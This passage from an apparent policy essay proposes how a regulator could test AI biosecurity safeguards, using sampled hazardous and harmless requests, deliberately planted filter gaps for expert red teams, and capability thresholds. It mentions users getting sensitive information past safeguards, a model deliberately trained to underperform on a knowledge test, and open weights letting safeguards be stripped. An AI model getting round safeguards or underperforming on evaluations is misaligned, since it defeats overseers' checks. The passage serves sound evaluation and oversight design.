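> The release version of the model, with its filters, receives 5,000 hazardous requests that the regulator draws at random from a private collection written by biosecurity specialists. It may give a useful answer to no more than 10. It also receives 1,000 harmless biology questions drawn at random from real use, and may block no more than 50.

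This has all four parts. Like the 5,000-task version of the robots.txt test, its first half would nearly always pass safeguards that let through 0.1 percent of hazardous requests and fail those that let through 0.5 percent. The second half stops a developer from passing by blocking every biology question. It would nearly always pass filters that block 3 percent of harmless questions and fail those that block 8 percent.

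Known cases are also far easier to make. A developer can switch off one layer of its filters, or deliberately leave a gap in them, and the regulator can count how often its testers notice. No one has to make anything dangerous, and the same filters can be broken in many different ways.

Because a random sample is weak evidence of what determined attackers could do, the regulator would also have to give several independent expert teams a fixed amount of time to attack the model, and measure how often they find the deliberate gaps. A developer's description of its safeguards is not enough, because 89.6 percent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Most of them worked with models released before Anthropic introduced its stronger filters, so the figure may be lower today.

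The regulator also needs a rule for which models must have safeguards. It can base this rule on a knowledge test, even though such a test can't measure how much a model helps novices. The rule could cover every model that scores at least as well as the average expert. This would include some harmless models, but their developers would only have to add filters, and developers of very weak models would avoid the expense. A developer might deliberately train a model to score badly, so the regulator would have to check for that too.

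So the requirement that companies already apply to themselves is not demonstrable as they word it. A trial could show part of it, that a given model does not double novices' success at stated harmless tasks, but it would need several hundred people and the result would soon be out of date. A regulator can now show whether a model scores above or below a stated mark on a knowledge test, and whether its safeguards stop nearly all of a stated collection of requests without blocking much legitimate work. Resistance to skilled attackers is testable in principle, but someone first has to measure how often the attacking teams fail to find a gap in the safeguards.

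The narrower requirement would work better than the original for any model that stays on its developer's servers. It would do almost nothing for a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. For those models, the regulator still faces the original question and has to decide on the release without a reliable test.
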